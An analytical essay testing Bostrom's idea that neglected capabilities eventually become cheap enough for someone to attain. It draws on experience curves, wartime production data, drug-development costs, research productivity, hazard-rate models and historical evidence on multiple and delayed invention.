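A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres. To follow the neurons' finest branches, researchers need images made of points a few tens of nanometres across, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). One cubic millimetre contains tens of trillions of such points. Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people check the tracing, a step called *proofreading*.

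The largest map of connections in a mouse brain so far covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and includes more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025).

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping the rest would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. The imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Even free imaging would cut the total by at most about 4%, so any large saving has to come from proofreading.

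E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make that saving with a method called PRISM. It labels each neuron with a random combination of proteins, which works like a barcode. If the software loses track of a branch, it can look for the same barcode on the other side of the gap. E11 Bio expects this, along with cheaper imaging and computing, to cut the cost of mapping a whole brain at least a hundredfold. That would reduce Wellcome's estimate to roughly $70–210 million.

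In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne are more optimistic still, suggesting that a mouse connectome could soon cost closer to $30 million. Payne also leads E11 Bio, so this forecast is not independent of E11 Bio's. The lower figure seems to require proofreading to cost almost nothing, because imaging alone would cost $20–30 million if light microscopes did it for a tenth of Wellcome's estimate, as E11 Bio expects.

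Light microscopes can't normally resolve such small details, so researchers first swell the tissue with a gel related to the absorbent in disposable nappies. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced version of this technique expands tissue at least 16 times in each direction. One microscope can then image about 1.3 cubic millimetres of the original tissue a year, so a mouse brain would take nearly 400 years. Faster microscopes could reduce this to about seven years, but their resolution isn't yet high enough.

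These forecasts come from people who are developing the technology or seeking money to develop it, while the figures for genomes and batteries record what people spent. The mouse connectome is also not really neglected. NINDS, the US institute for research on neurological disorders, lists eleven grants in a brain-mapping programme, several for methods of mapping a whole mouse brain. Google Research is starting with a small part of the mouse brain, work it compares with the early years of the Human Genome Project.

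Suppose the map would have cost $10 billion in 2023 and that somebody will pay $100 million for it. The cost will reach $100 million in about 2050 if it falls as fast as battery prices have since 2010, or in about 2028 if it falls as fast as the cost of sequencing did between 2006 and 2015. Which rate is closer depends mostly on how much of the proofreading can be automated.

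## Whether costs fall when nobody works on the technology

In the threshold model, a neglected technology gets cheaper every year whatever people do. Many economists and engineers think instead that costs fall because people make things. Workers get quicker with practice, managers find waste, and suppliers build better machines once they have enough customers. If that is the whole explanation, a technology that nobody makes will never get cheaper, and Bostrom's second mechanism will not work for the neglected technologies it is meant to cover.

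### Two laws

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Engineers have since found similar patterns in many industries, and they call the pattern *Wright's law* or the *experience curve*. If a product costs C₀ when people have made Q₀ units in total, its cost after Q units is:

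C = C₀(Q/Q₀)^(−w)

The exponent *w* measures how quickly costs fall as experience grows. When *w* is 0.32, each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 20%. *From Sputnik to Starship* puts *w* at about 0.34 for space launches, so the cost per kilogram has fallen by about 21% with each doubling of the total payload capacity launched.

The main alternative is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost depends only on time, as in the threshold model:

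C = C₀e^(−gt)

Suppose *g* is 10% and everybody stops making the product. After ten years its cost has fallen to 37% of the original under Moore's law, but under Wright's law it hasn't changed, because Q is still Q₀.

Many neglected technologies survive with a few enthusiasts making a few units. Under Wright's law, their costs still fall, but slowly. If a workshop makes ten units a year, it has made 100 after ten years, 200 after 20, 400 after 40 and 800 after 80. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If each one cuts the cost by about 20%, the cost roughly halves between year 10 and year 80.

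For a technology that sells well, the two laws are very hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate *r*, then Q = Q₀e^(rt), and putting this into Wright's law gives:

C = C₀e^(−wrt)

So the cost falls at a steady rate of *w* × *r* a year, as it would under Moore's law. Devendra Sahal, who studied how technologies develop, pointed this out in 1979. If *w* is 0.32 and production grows by 30% a year, the cost falls by 9.6% a year.

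Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each law to the early part of a technology's history and used it to forecast the rest. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a similar result. When one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's was usually off in the same direction by about the same amount.

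Neither test provides much evidence about what happens to costs when a technology is neglected. Nagy and colleagues' database included only technologies with at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which rules out cases like the four-rotor helicopter that the US Army abandoned in 1924. Annual output of the technologies it did include rarely fell much.

Both laws could be partly true. The economist William Nordhaus combines them:

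C = C₀(Q/Q₀)^(−w)e^(−gt)

Here *g* is the part of the fall in cost that would happen even if nobody made the technology, and Bostrom's argument depends on it. But if costs fall by 10% a year while production grows by 30%, a *w* of one third with a *g* of zero, a *w* of zero with a *g* of 10%, and a *w* of 0.2 with a *g* of 4% all fit equally well. Nagy and colleagues tried the combined formula and dropped it because it matched past costs well but forecast later ones badly.

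*Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (Pueyo, 2019) reports that Nordhaus estimated from American data that *g* is typically about 1% a year. This is the slowest case in the threshold model, where costs take 690 years to fall a thousandfold.

### Armoured cars and bombers

Sales figures are also hard to interpret because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so production would rise as costs fell even if production did nothing to lower them. To tell whether production lowers costs, we need a case in which output rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with price.

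*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines American military production during the Second World War, when the armed forces ordered what the fighting required and put speed of delivery well ahead of price. Orders also varied over time. Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling anyway, which suggests that the total number built mattered more than the number built each month.

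Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime data and used the combined formula to divide the fall in costs between experience and time:

| Data | Measure of cost | Share due to experience | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 records for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Hours of labour per unit | 67% | 33% |
| 523 military products | Cost per unit, early and late in the war | 40% | 60% |
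| Seven branches of the War Department | Contract prices | 46% | 54% |

The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps the earlier version's conclusion that production experience and a time trend independent of it contributed about equally to the falling costs of US military products in World War II. So Wright's law is not the whole explanation, and the strict form of the objection, that costs fall only as production accumulates, is wrong.

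But the share due to time is probably larger than a neglected technology would get. Every product in the data was in production, and factories all over the country were installing new equipment. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product, and they accept that research could have inflated their estimates for both time and experience. They think the problem is small, because military research mostly aimed at better weapons rather than cheaper ones. In the first set of data, the time trend alone cut labour by 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year. An aeroplane nobody was building is very unlikely to have become cheaper to build nearly that fast.

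The second set covers a much wider range of products, and its time trend is about 5% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes 138 years. That is much shorter than 690 years, but the gap between the two figures means we can say little about dates, even if we agree that neglected technologies get cheaper.

Lafond and colleagues also got much steadier results from the labour data than from the contract prices. The contract prices cover only seven series, and the effect of experience disappeared when they let each branch have its own time trend, although the uncertainty was large.

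Stopping production can even raise costs. The economist Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's TriStar airliner, whose output fell steeply in the mid-1970s. He estimated in 2000 that Lockheed lost the benefit of about 40% of its production experience every year, as workers left or forgot what they had learned. At that rate, less than 1% would remain after ten years. Lost experience may have pushed up the cost of building abandoned technologies, such as the rigid airship, for a while, even as engines and materials improved.

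### Progress before the first sale

Wright's law describes the cost of making another unit of something people already make. Bostrom's claim concerns the effort it takes to achieve a capability for the first time. The formula can't be used to estimate that effort because it divides by Q₀, which is zero before the first unit exists. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021) warn in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* that experience curves are valid only after a technology reaches the market, and that its cost may rise before then.

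In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) found 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved greatly while nobody was producing them commercially. The improvements came from new materials, new processes and smaller features. Funk adds in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that new materials made most of these improvements possible, and that advances in science help engineers find better designs.

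This is good evidence that a technology can get cheaper without customers. But researchers were working on all 13 technologies, and Funk and Magee attribute the improvements to deliberate research and development. A technology that nobody sells or studies can get cheaper only through improvements that people make for other reasons.

### What solar power borrowed

Solar power shows how large those borrowed improvements can be. A 2025 study by Jessika Trancik's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined 81 innovations that had lowered the cost of solar power systems since 1970. Many came from outside the solar industry, including from semiconductors, metallurgy, glassmaking and oil and gas drilling. Ouassou and colleagues likewise attribute much of the historical improvement in solar cells to the semiconductor industry.

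The solar industry still had to find and adapt these innovations, and it had the money to do so because governments and customers were buying panels. The list also works backwards from a success, so, like the studies of weapons and medicines, it can't show how often borrowed innovations are enough.

But an innovation can make a neglected technology cheaper even if nobody applies it straight away. Suppose nobody tried to build a solar panel until 2030. The first person to try could still use a better coating that glassmakers developed in 1990, along with other people's advances from the forty years in between. The cost of achieving a neglected capability can therefore fall a long way without showing up in any data, because there is no product on sale whose price could fall.

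### The parts that nothing else uses

How far it can drop depends on how much of the cost lies in parts that other people are improving. Suppose that 70% of a technology's cost is in shared parts, which get cheaper by 15% a year, and 30% is in parts that only this technology uses, which nobody improves. After *t* years, the fraction of the original cost that remains is:

0.3 + 0.7e^(−0.15t)

After 20 years the total cost is 33.5% of the original, and the unshared parts make up 90% of what remains. The total falls by nearly 10% in the first year but by only about 1.4% in the twenty-first, and it can never go below 30% of the original.

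Ouassou and colleagues give the same kind of formula for energy technologies, with experience in place of time. They also describe a study by Böhm and colleagues of a device that makes hydrogen. One kind of metal plate initially accounted for 51% of the cost of each cell in the device. The study projected that this share would fall to 24% once manufacturers had made a thousand times as many cells, because the plates get cheaper faster than the other parts.

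For Bostrom's argument, the fraction of the cost that comes from unshared parts matters more than how fast the shared parts improve. If a capability costs a thousand times more than anyone will pay, improvements in the shared parts can close the gap on their own only if the unshared parts make up less than a thousandth of the original cost. That seems unlikely for most technologies.

The example is too pessimistic in one way, because people make unshared parts with shared tools. A bracket that fits only one machine still gets cheaper when 3D printers improve. If the unshared parts in the example get cheaper by 1% a year, the total cost after 20 years is 28% of the original, and it no longer has a floor. The total still falls very slowly once the shared parts are cheap, because the unshared parts then make up almost all of it.

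It is also hard to know which parts are shared. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) shows how much depends on this in the case of electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Alkaline electrolysers use cheap materials such as nickel, and the chemical industry has long used them to make chlorine. The newer PEM type uses a membrane coated with platinum and iridium. The world has about 24 gigawatts of electrolysers, almost all of them alkaline, and only about one gigawatt of PEM.

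Suppose people build only alkaline electrolysers from now on. PEM electrolysers will get cheaper too if the two types share one experience curve, but won't improve at all if they have separate curves. Atouife and Jenkins think some knowledge probably passes between the two, but not everything. Without any demand for PEM, nobody would build the specialised factories that coat its membranes, so nobody would learn to run them better.

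Sharing a curve makes it more expensive to bring down the cost of a technology that people do work on. If each doubling of capacity cuts costs by 20%, it takes just over three doublings to halve the cost of the PEM *stack*, the part that splits the water, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt. On its own curve, PEM has to grow from one gigawatt to about nine, at a total cost of about $3 billion. On the shared curve, the combined capacity has to grow from 24 gigawatts to about 207, at a cost of about $60 billion.

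With a shared curve, a neglected technology progresses even if nobody works on it, but a small group that tries to speed it up will achieve little. With a separate curve, it progresses only if somebody makes it, but the first few doublings require few units. Somebody who has made one unit needs to make only 1,023 more to complete ten doublings, which would cut the cost by 89%. This supports Bostrom a little, since even if Wright's law is strictly true, a modest effort can greatly reduce the cost of something hardly anyone has made. But somebody still has to make that effort, and it may not be modest if each unit is a power station.

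Most of the cost of an electrolysis plant lies outside the stack, in compressors, tanks, design and construction. Atouife and Jenkins assume that both types benefit from experience with these parts of the plant, which would help a neglected type. But much of that experience may stay in the country where people gained it, because it concerns local workers, firms and permits. Atouife and Jenkins calculate that the parts outside the stack would cost about $215 more per kilowatt in the United States in 2030 if experience stays local than if it spreads around the world. A technology may therefore get cheaper in China while its cost hardly changes in a country where nobody builds anything like it.

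### When the parts depend on each other

Even a cheap shared part may not fit a technology's other components. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as a set of components, each of which affects some of the others. An inventor picks a component at random and tries a new version, which also changes the costs of the components it affects. She keeps the new version only if the total cost of that component and the ones it affects goes down.

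In the simplest version, each component affects *d* components, including itself, and the technology's cost falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/*d*. This assumes that new costs are spread evenly between zero and a maximum; if low costs are rarer, progress is slower. When *d* is 1, each component affects only itself, and ten times as many attempts cut the cost to a tenth. When *d* is 3, the same reduction takes a thousand times as many attempts, and each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, as with Wright's aeroplanes. The number of components does not affect the long-run rate of decline.

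In this model, costs fall only through attempts to improve the technology, so the cost of a technology that nobody works on stays the same. Somebody could still substitute a better component from another field. If that component doesn't affect the others, the technology gets the full benefit. If it affects several others, it may make them more expensive, and the inventor will reject it or have to redesign them. A neglected technology made of standard, separate parts should therefore gain much more from progress elsewhere than one whose parts all depend on each other.

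When some components are more connected than others, the most connected ones can become bottlenecks. In one of McNerney and colleagues' simulations, a single component improved much more slowly than the rest until it made up most of the cost. After that, the total cost stayed flat for long periods and occasionally dropped suddenly. So a long period without progress doesn't prove that a technology has reached its limit, but the cost won't drop again unless someone keeps trying to improve the bottleneck.

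### Costs that went back up

Some costs have stopped falling, or have risen, even while large industries were working on the technology. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) tracks the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. Between 1902 and 1970 it fell by 90%, from about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour to about 3 (in 2006 dollars). More than half of this fall came from improved efficiency. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and by the 1960s the average plant turned about a third.

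Then efficiency stopped improving, and by 2006 the total cost had risen by almost 2 cents, mainly because the cost of building a plant doubled between 1970 and 1987. New laws required pollution controls, plants took longer to build and construction workers became less productive, but McNerney and colleagues say nobody fully understands the increase. Atouife and Jenkins note that the cost of nuclear reactors has also risen over time worldwide, although South Korea lowered its own.

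Coal power also has a minimum cost. Even if the power station were free, the electricity would cost as much as the coal used to produce it, and the price of coal has gone up and down for over a century without any long-term trend.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that part of the extra money bought cleaner air, so the later plants provided a different and better capability. That is fair for the pollution controls, but it also means that a neglected capability can get more expensive, because society may demand that it be safer and cleaner by the time somebody tries to build it.

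### Better instruments, dearer drugs

Drug development is a more serious problem for the second mechanism, because it got more expensive even as its tools improved. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. By 2010 a billion dollars bought about an eightieth as many drugs as in 1950. They called this trend *Eroom's law*, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Over part of the same period, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the cost of testing a chemical against a biological target fell about tenfold.

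Cheaper instruments and better understanding have not been enough to sharply reduce the cost of developing a new drug. Scannell and colleagues suggest four reasons. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good existing ones, which are often cheap. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies spent too freely when they were doing well. They may also have relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of chemicals against single molecules, which might be a worse way to find drugs than the older method of testing chemicals on animals.

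These reasons don't all apply to neglected diseases. A new drug for high blood pressure has to compete with several good ones, while a drug for a disease with no good treatment has far less to beat. But regulators want evidence of safety whatever the disease. Clinical trials also require patients, doctors and time, and faster sequencing doesn't make patients recover or relapse any sooner.

The trend has since changed. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that the number of new drugs per billion dollars had been rising since about 2010. They attributed much of the rise to better information about which targets in the body cause disease, including evidence from human genetics. Cheap sequencing may therefore have made drugs cheaper to develop, but only after decades of rising costs.

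### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth from research divided by the number of researchers. They find it falling in almost everything they measure, including computer chips, crops and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, it halves about every 13 years.

The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. At that ratio, if the industry still had only as many researchers as it did then, a doubling would now take about 36 years.

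The tools that neglected technologies need don't improve by themselves. In the threshold model, *g* depends on other people's research budgets continuing to grow. If the number of researchers stopped growing, *g* would shrink, and a neglected capability might remain too expensive even though research continued.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They linked American patents to the firms that own them over 45 years and found that the number of patents per researcher had risen. The link between a firm's patents and its growth was also fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patents had weakened. If they are right, Bloom and colleagues wrongly attribute the slowdown in growth to research. But patents vary greatly in value, and firms may have become keener to file them, so the rise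 in patents per researcher doesn't prove that useful ideas come as easily as before. It also doesn't affect the figures for chips, which compare the number of researchers with a physical result.

These studies cover fields where many people have looked for ideas for a long time. Researchers usually take the easy ideas first, so a field that nobody has worked in may still have most of its easy ideas left. Falling productivity in crowded fields could also lead some researchers to move into empty ones. The decline in research productivity therefore threatens neglected capabilities mainly by slowing the improvement of general tools.

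### Tools that suit some ideas better than others

General tools may also help some technologies more than others. Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that ideas in computing often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Researchers had the basic method for training neural networks by the 1980s, but the networks became widely successful only around 2012, when researchers trained them on graphics chips. These chips were made for video games but happened to be good at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need.

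Up to that point the story supports Bostrom, because gamers paid for the tool that made a less favoured idea cheap. But once neural networks had succeeded, manufacturers designed new chips for them. Hooker's example of an idea that suffers from this is capsule networks, a different design that relies on operations these chips do badly. Someone working on such an idea gets far less useful computing for her money than her rivals do. The cost of her experiments may still fall, but more slowly than the headline price of computing. So when we estimate *g* for a neglected technology, we should use the rate for tools that suit it, which may be much lower than the rate for the tools most people buy.

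Automated research might raise *g* for almost everything at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI systems able to do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, across many fields. Nearly every technology needs skilled labour, so making it cheap would lower the cost of neglected routes as well as popular ones. Even the unshared parts could become cheaper, since the same system that designs a popular component could design an unpopular one. But people would still have to pay for materials and equipment, and wait for slow experiments.

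## Who makes the last small effort

A capability arrives by a neglected route only if somebody takes that route, however cheap it becomes. A $10,000 project that interests nobody can go undone for as long as a $10 billion one. Bostrom's second mechanism therefore depends on how many people could make the tiny effort and how likely each of them is to try.

### A chance every year

The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that somebody attains a capability that nobody has attained yet. A simple estimate is:

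h = n × p

*n* is the number of people or organisations that can afford the attempt, and *p* is the chance that any one of them tries and succeeds in a given year. If *n* is 200 laboratories and *p* is one in 20,000, *h* is 1% a year. Falling costs raise *h* by increasing *n*.

If *h* stays at 1%, the chance that nobody has attained the capability after a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that somebody has attained it is therefore about 63%, and this rises to over 99% after five centuries. More generally, the chance that nobody ever attains the capability is e^(−*H*), where *H* is the hazard added up over all time. At a steady 1%, *H* is infinite, so that chance is zero.

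If *h* starts at 1% but shrinks by 5% of its value each year, *H* never exceeds 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The chance that anyone ever attains the capability is then 18%, and nearly all of that chance falls in the first fifty years.

The hazard can shrink like this even while the route gets cheaper. If the number of people who can afford the attempt grows by 5% a year, but the chance that each of them tries falls by 10% a year, *h* falls by about 5% a year. Interest might fade because the people who understood the problem retire, or because another product meets most of the need. Governments can also lower the hazard, for example with a ban.

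A shrinking hazard doesn't always stop the capability from arriving. If the hazard *h* is 1/(100 + *t*) per year after *t* years, it starts at 1% and halves in the first century, but the cumulative hazard *H* still grows without limit. The capability has a 50% chance of arriving within a century, 90% within 900 years and 99% within 9,900.

Bostrom reasons in the same way elsewhere in his 2009 essay, about the idea that civilisation might repeatedly collapse and recover. He argues that if each cycle has some chance of ending the pattern, through extinction or a breakthrough to a much higher level of technology, the pattern will end with probability one unless that chance shrinks to zero fast enough. His remark about the tiny effort needs a similar condition, but he does not give one.

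The formula also assumes that the actors decide independently. If all 200 laboratories ignore an idea because their staff learned from the same textbook, they behave more like one actor than 200 independent ones.

### Inventions with several inventors

The best evidence that many people try comes from *multiples*, which are discoveries or inventions that two or more people make independently. If any one of those people had never worked on the problem, the capability would still have arrived.

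In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Their search covered 1420 to 1901, according to Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010). They found five men with a claim to the steamboat and at least six who had thought of an electric railway. Most of the repeats came within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*.

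In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton collected about 260 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by two or more people. In about a fifth of them, the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in about a third they came ten or more years apart. The long gaps are more useful evidence here because they suggest that the opportunity to make the discovery lasted for years.

Merton argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones made only once are what need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes one of his examples, the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many discoveries that other people later made again. In 1781 Cavendish found the relation between current and voltage that we call Ohm's law. Georg Ohm published it in 1827, and few people knew that Cavendish had found it first until James Clerk Maxwell edited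 his papers in 1879. The 46 years between Cavendish's discovery and Ohm's publication give a rough indication of how long it can take for a lost discovery to be made again.

But Merton didn't think that discoveries were inevitable whatever people did. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he points out that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so we don't know how many scientists have to work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. If too few do, he writes, the discovery may be far from inevitable in that period. He also thought that one scientist of genius could do the work of many others, so the number of scientists isn't all that matters.

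Lemley (2011), a patent lawyer at Stanford, writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that almost every one was invented by two or more teams at about the same time. He adds that 90–98% of modern patent lawsuits are against people who came up with the invention independently.

Howells and Katznelson (2011), in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"*, say Lemley gets the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and others. Lemley rejects their criticism in *Lemley Responds* (2011).

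Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same invention. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history of Edison's light bulb that lists 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs. Edison was one of many inventors if the capability is making a wire glow, but one of far fewer if it is lighting a room every evening at a price people will pay.

*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) gives a more systematic count. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list. For each, he looked for other people who had described a workable version, seriously tried to build one or succeeded, and he tried to exclude those who had merely copied. He found such people for 105 of the inventions (55%). For 72 inventions (38%), more than one of them succeeded or came close. The share didn't clearly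 change over the period. This is a lot of duplication, but well short of Lemley's "almost all".

Lemley's explanations for multiples suggest how far we can expect multiples among neglected capabilities. One explanation is demand. Many inventors will try to supply something that customers suddenly want, but neglected capabilities mostly lack such demand. Another is a sudden change in supply. If batteries become much cheaper, many people will think of portable versions of things that used to need a plug. This could help a neglected capability if some of those people think of it.

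### A thousand pickers, a thousand apples

These lists contain only things somebody found. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate how much nobody finds. He imagined a tree with 1,000 ripe apples and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random.

Each picker has a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing a particular apple. The chance that all 1,000 miss it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 37%. This is the hazard formula again, with *H* equal to 1. Price compared the number of people reaching for each apple with the number of people making each of Merton's discoveries:

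| People reaching for the same apple | Apples in the model | Discoveries in Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |

The match is surprisingly good for such a simple model, although Merton counted more discoveries with five or more finders than the model predicts. In the model, 264 of the 632 picked apples (42%) have more than one picker, which is close to the 38% of Potter's inventions with more than one success or near-success.

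If the comparison holds, people can duplicate plenty of each other's work and still miss over a third of what is available. Doubling the number of pickers still leaves 135 apples, and tripling it leaves 50. Clearing the tree at random takes about 7,500 picks on average, including 1,000 for the last apple.

Unlike the blindfolded pickers, real researchers can read what others have published. If a second thousand pickers can see which apples are gone, and each chooses at random among the 368 that remain, only about 24 will be left. So publication should help neglected discoveries a great deal, as long as people who find one apple taken reach for another on the same tree.

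But Price's 37% depends on every apple being equally likely to be picked. Suppose the tree has another thousand apples, on high branches, and nobody reaches for them. The numbers of pairs, triples and quadruples stay the same, but 68% of the apples now remain unpicked. Counting multiples therefore can't show how many apples are on high branches, which is where neglected capabilities are most likely to be.

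### How often an idea has a second finder

*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, brings together several other studies that try to measure duplication across a whole field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit each protein structure they work out in a shared database, usually before publishing it, so Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could see when two teams had worked on the same one. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. The US patent office decided 1,329 disputes between rival inventors from 1998 to 2014, which is about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from a similar period.

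Clancy turns the scientific figures into a hazard rate. If you drop a project that would have taken a year, and the chance of somebody else publishing the same result stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. If the project would have taken two years, and the 2–3% chance applies to each two-year period instead, the figure is 74–82%.

On these numbers, Bostrom's claim looks weak over 20 years but much stronger over longer periods. If the chance of a discovery is 2.5% a year, the chance that somebody makes it within a century is 92%. At 0.1% a year, a rate Clancy thinks some of the evidence could support, it is under 10%.

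The average also hides large differences between ideas. Suppose that a quarter of ideas have a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year and the rest have none. The average is still 2.5% in the first year, but 78% of the ideas have not been rediscovered after 20 years, and 75% never will be.

Clancy thinks ideas do differ in roughly this way, because researchers crowd around the ones that look important. Protein structures that two teams worked out averaged 26 citations after five years, compared with 17 for those that one team worked out. In one dataset, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as a typical group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody will find it within 20 years is only 12%.

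This supports Bostrom's restriction to "important" capabilities, but only when people can see the importance in advance. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are the ones that turn out to matter when hardly anyone expected them to. Potter is less worried because his list includes discoveries, such as electrical induction, whose importance became clear only later, and duplication was still common. He calls this weak evidence because he didn't separate those cases from the rest.

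The Cold War provides a rough test, because American and Soviet mathematicians worked partly in isolation from each other for decades. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America he thought might help. When contact improved around 1990, he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Cases like his show that many capable people can miss something for decades, although we can't tell how many results both sides found.

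Clancy's rates may be too low for capabilities in general, because another team can get the same result with a different design. But they are probably not too low for a capability that nobody wants.

### Inventions that could have come sooner

If enough people are always looking for inventions, they should appear soon after they become possible. The economist Alex Tabarrok has collected apparent exceptions, which he calls ideas behind their time. The historian Anton Howes gives the example of the flying shuttle, a device for passing thread through a loom. John Kay patented it in England in 1733, although it required little more than wood and string and people had been weaving for thousands of years. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, has asked why the bicycle also took so long. In 1817 Karl von Drais built a two-wheeler that riders pushed along with their feet, but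 pedal bicycles became popular only in the 1860s.

Potter looked at the delays more systematically in another essay, which the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes. He asked Claude, an AI model, to estimate when each of 166 major inventions first became possible. For each one, Claude gave the earliest date when somebody could plausibly have made it and the earliest date when making it would have been straightforward. 90% of the inventions appeared within 50 years of the straightforward date, but only 64% appeared within 50 years of the plausible one. Thirty came more than a century after the plausible date, including eight that came more than a thousand years after it.

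The delays seem to have got shorter. All 60 inventions made after 1900 appeared within 50 years of the straightforward date, and 29 of the 30 with the longest delays came before 1900. This suggests that *h* has risen as more people have had the education, money and time to invent. But Potter warns that the dates are an AI's best guesses, not the work of historians. His list also includes only delays that ended by 1970.

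Sometimes people do have the idea, publish it and get ignored. Gregor Mendel reported his laws of inheritance in peas in 1866, but biologists took little notice until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar results. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues looked for papers like Mendel's, known as *sleeping beauties*, among more than 22 million scientific articles. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the first year to its citations in its best year, then measured how far its citations fell below that line in the years between. They found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers.

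One of the most extreme cases of delayed recognition was a 1958 paper by William Hummers and Richard Offeman on making graphite oxide. Its citations took off almost fifty years later. Another was Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis, a way to summarise many measurements with a few. It became widely cited only around 2002. But a capability can be available even when a paper describing it is ignored. Harold Hotelling had developed Pearson's method again in the 1930s, and many people used it.

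### Was something missing?

A defender of Bostrom can reply that these ideas were not ready. The graphite oxide paper became useful after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, because graphite oxide offered a cheap way to make similar sheets in bulk. Before then, few people had a reason to read it.

Potter gives a similar explanation for some of the longest delays on his list, where the first version of the invention didn't work well enough to be useful. Somebody could have built Drais's two-wheeler in antiquity, but it wasn't very practical, and a useful bicycle needed the better manufacturing of the later 19th century. John Loud's ballpoint pen of 1888 could also have come much earlier, but it worked badly. Useful ballpoints are hard to make, and credit for them usually goes to László Bíró in 1938. Crawford agrees that the bicycle needed better materials,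 but he gives more weight to wealth and to a culture that encouraged invention.

The danger with this reply is that a defender can always suggest another missing ingredient, so we need to check what a particular invention required. The flying shuttle is a hard case for the defender because it was so simple.

To weave cloth, a weaver passes a thread, wound on a shuttle, from side to side between two layers of lengthwise threads. Before Kay, the weaver threw the shuttle with one hand and caught it with the other, so one person could weave only as wide as she could comfortably reach. Wider cloth took two people. Kay put a box at each end of a wooden track and a small block in each box, then tied both blocks to a cord. When the weaver jerked the cord, a block knocked the shuttle across the loom into the other box. One person could now weave wide cloth alone, and faster.

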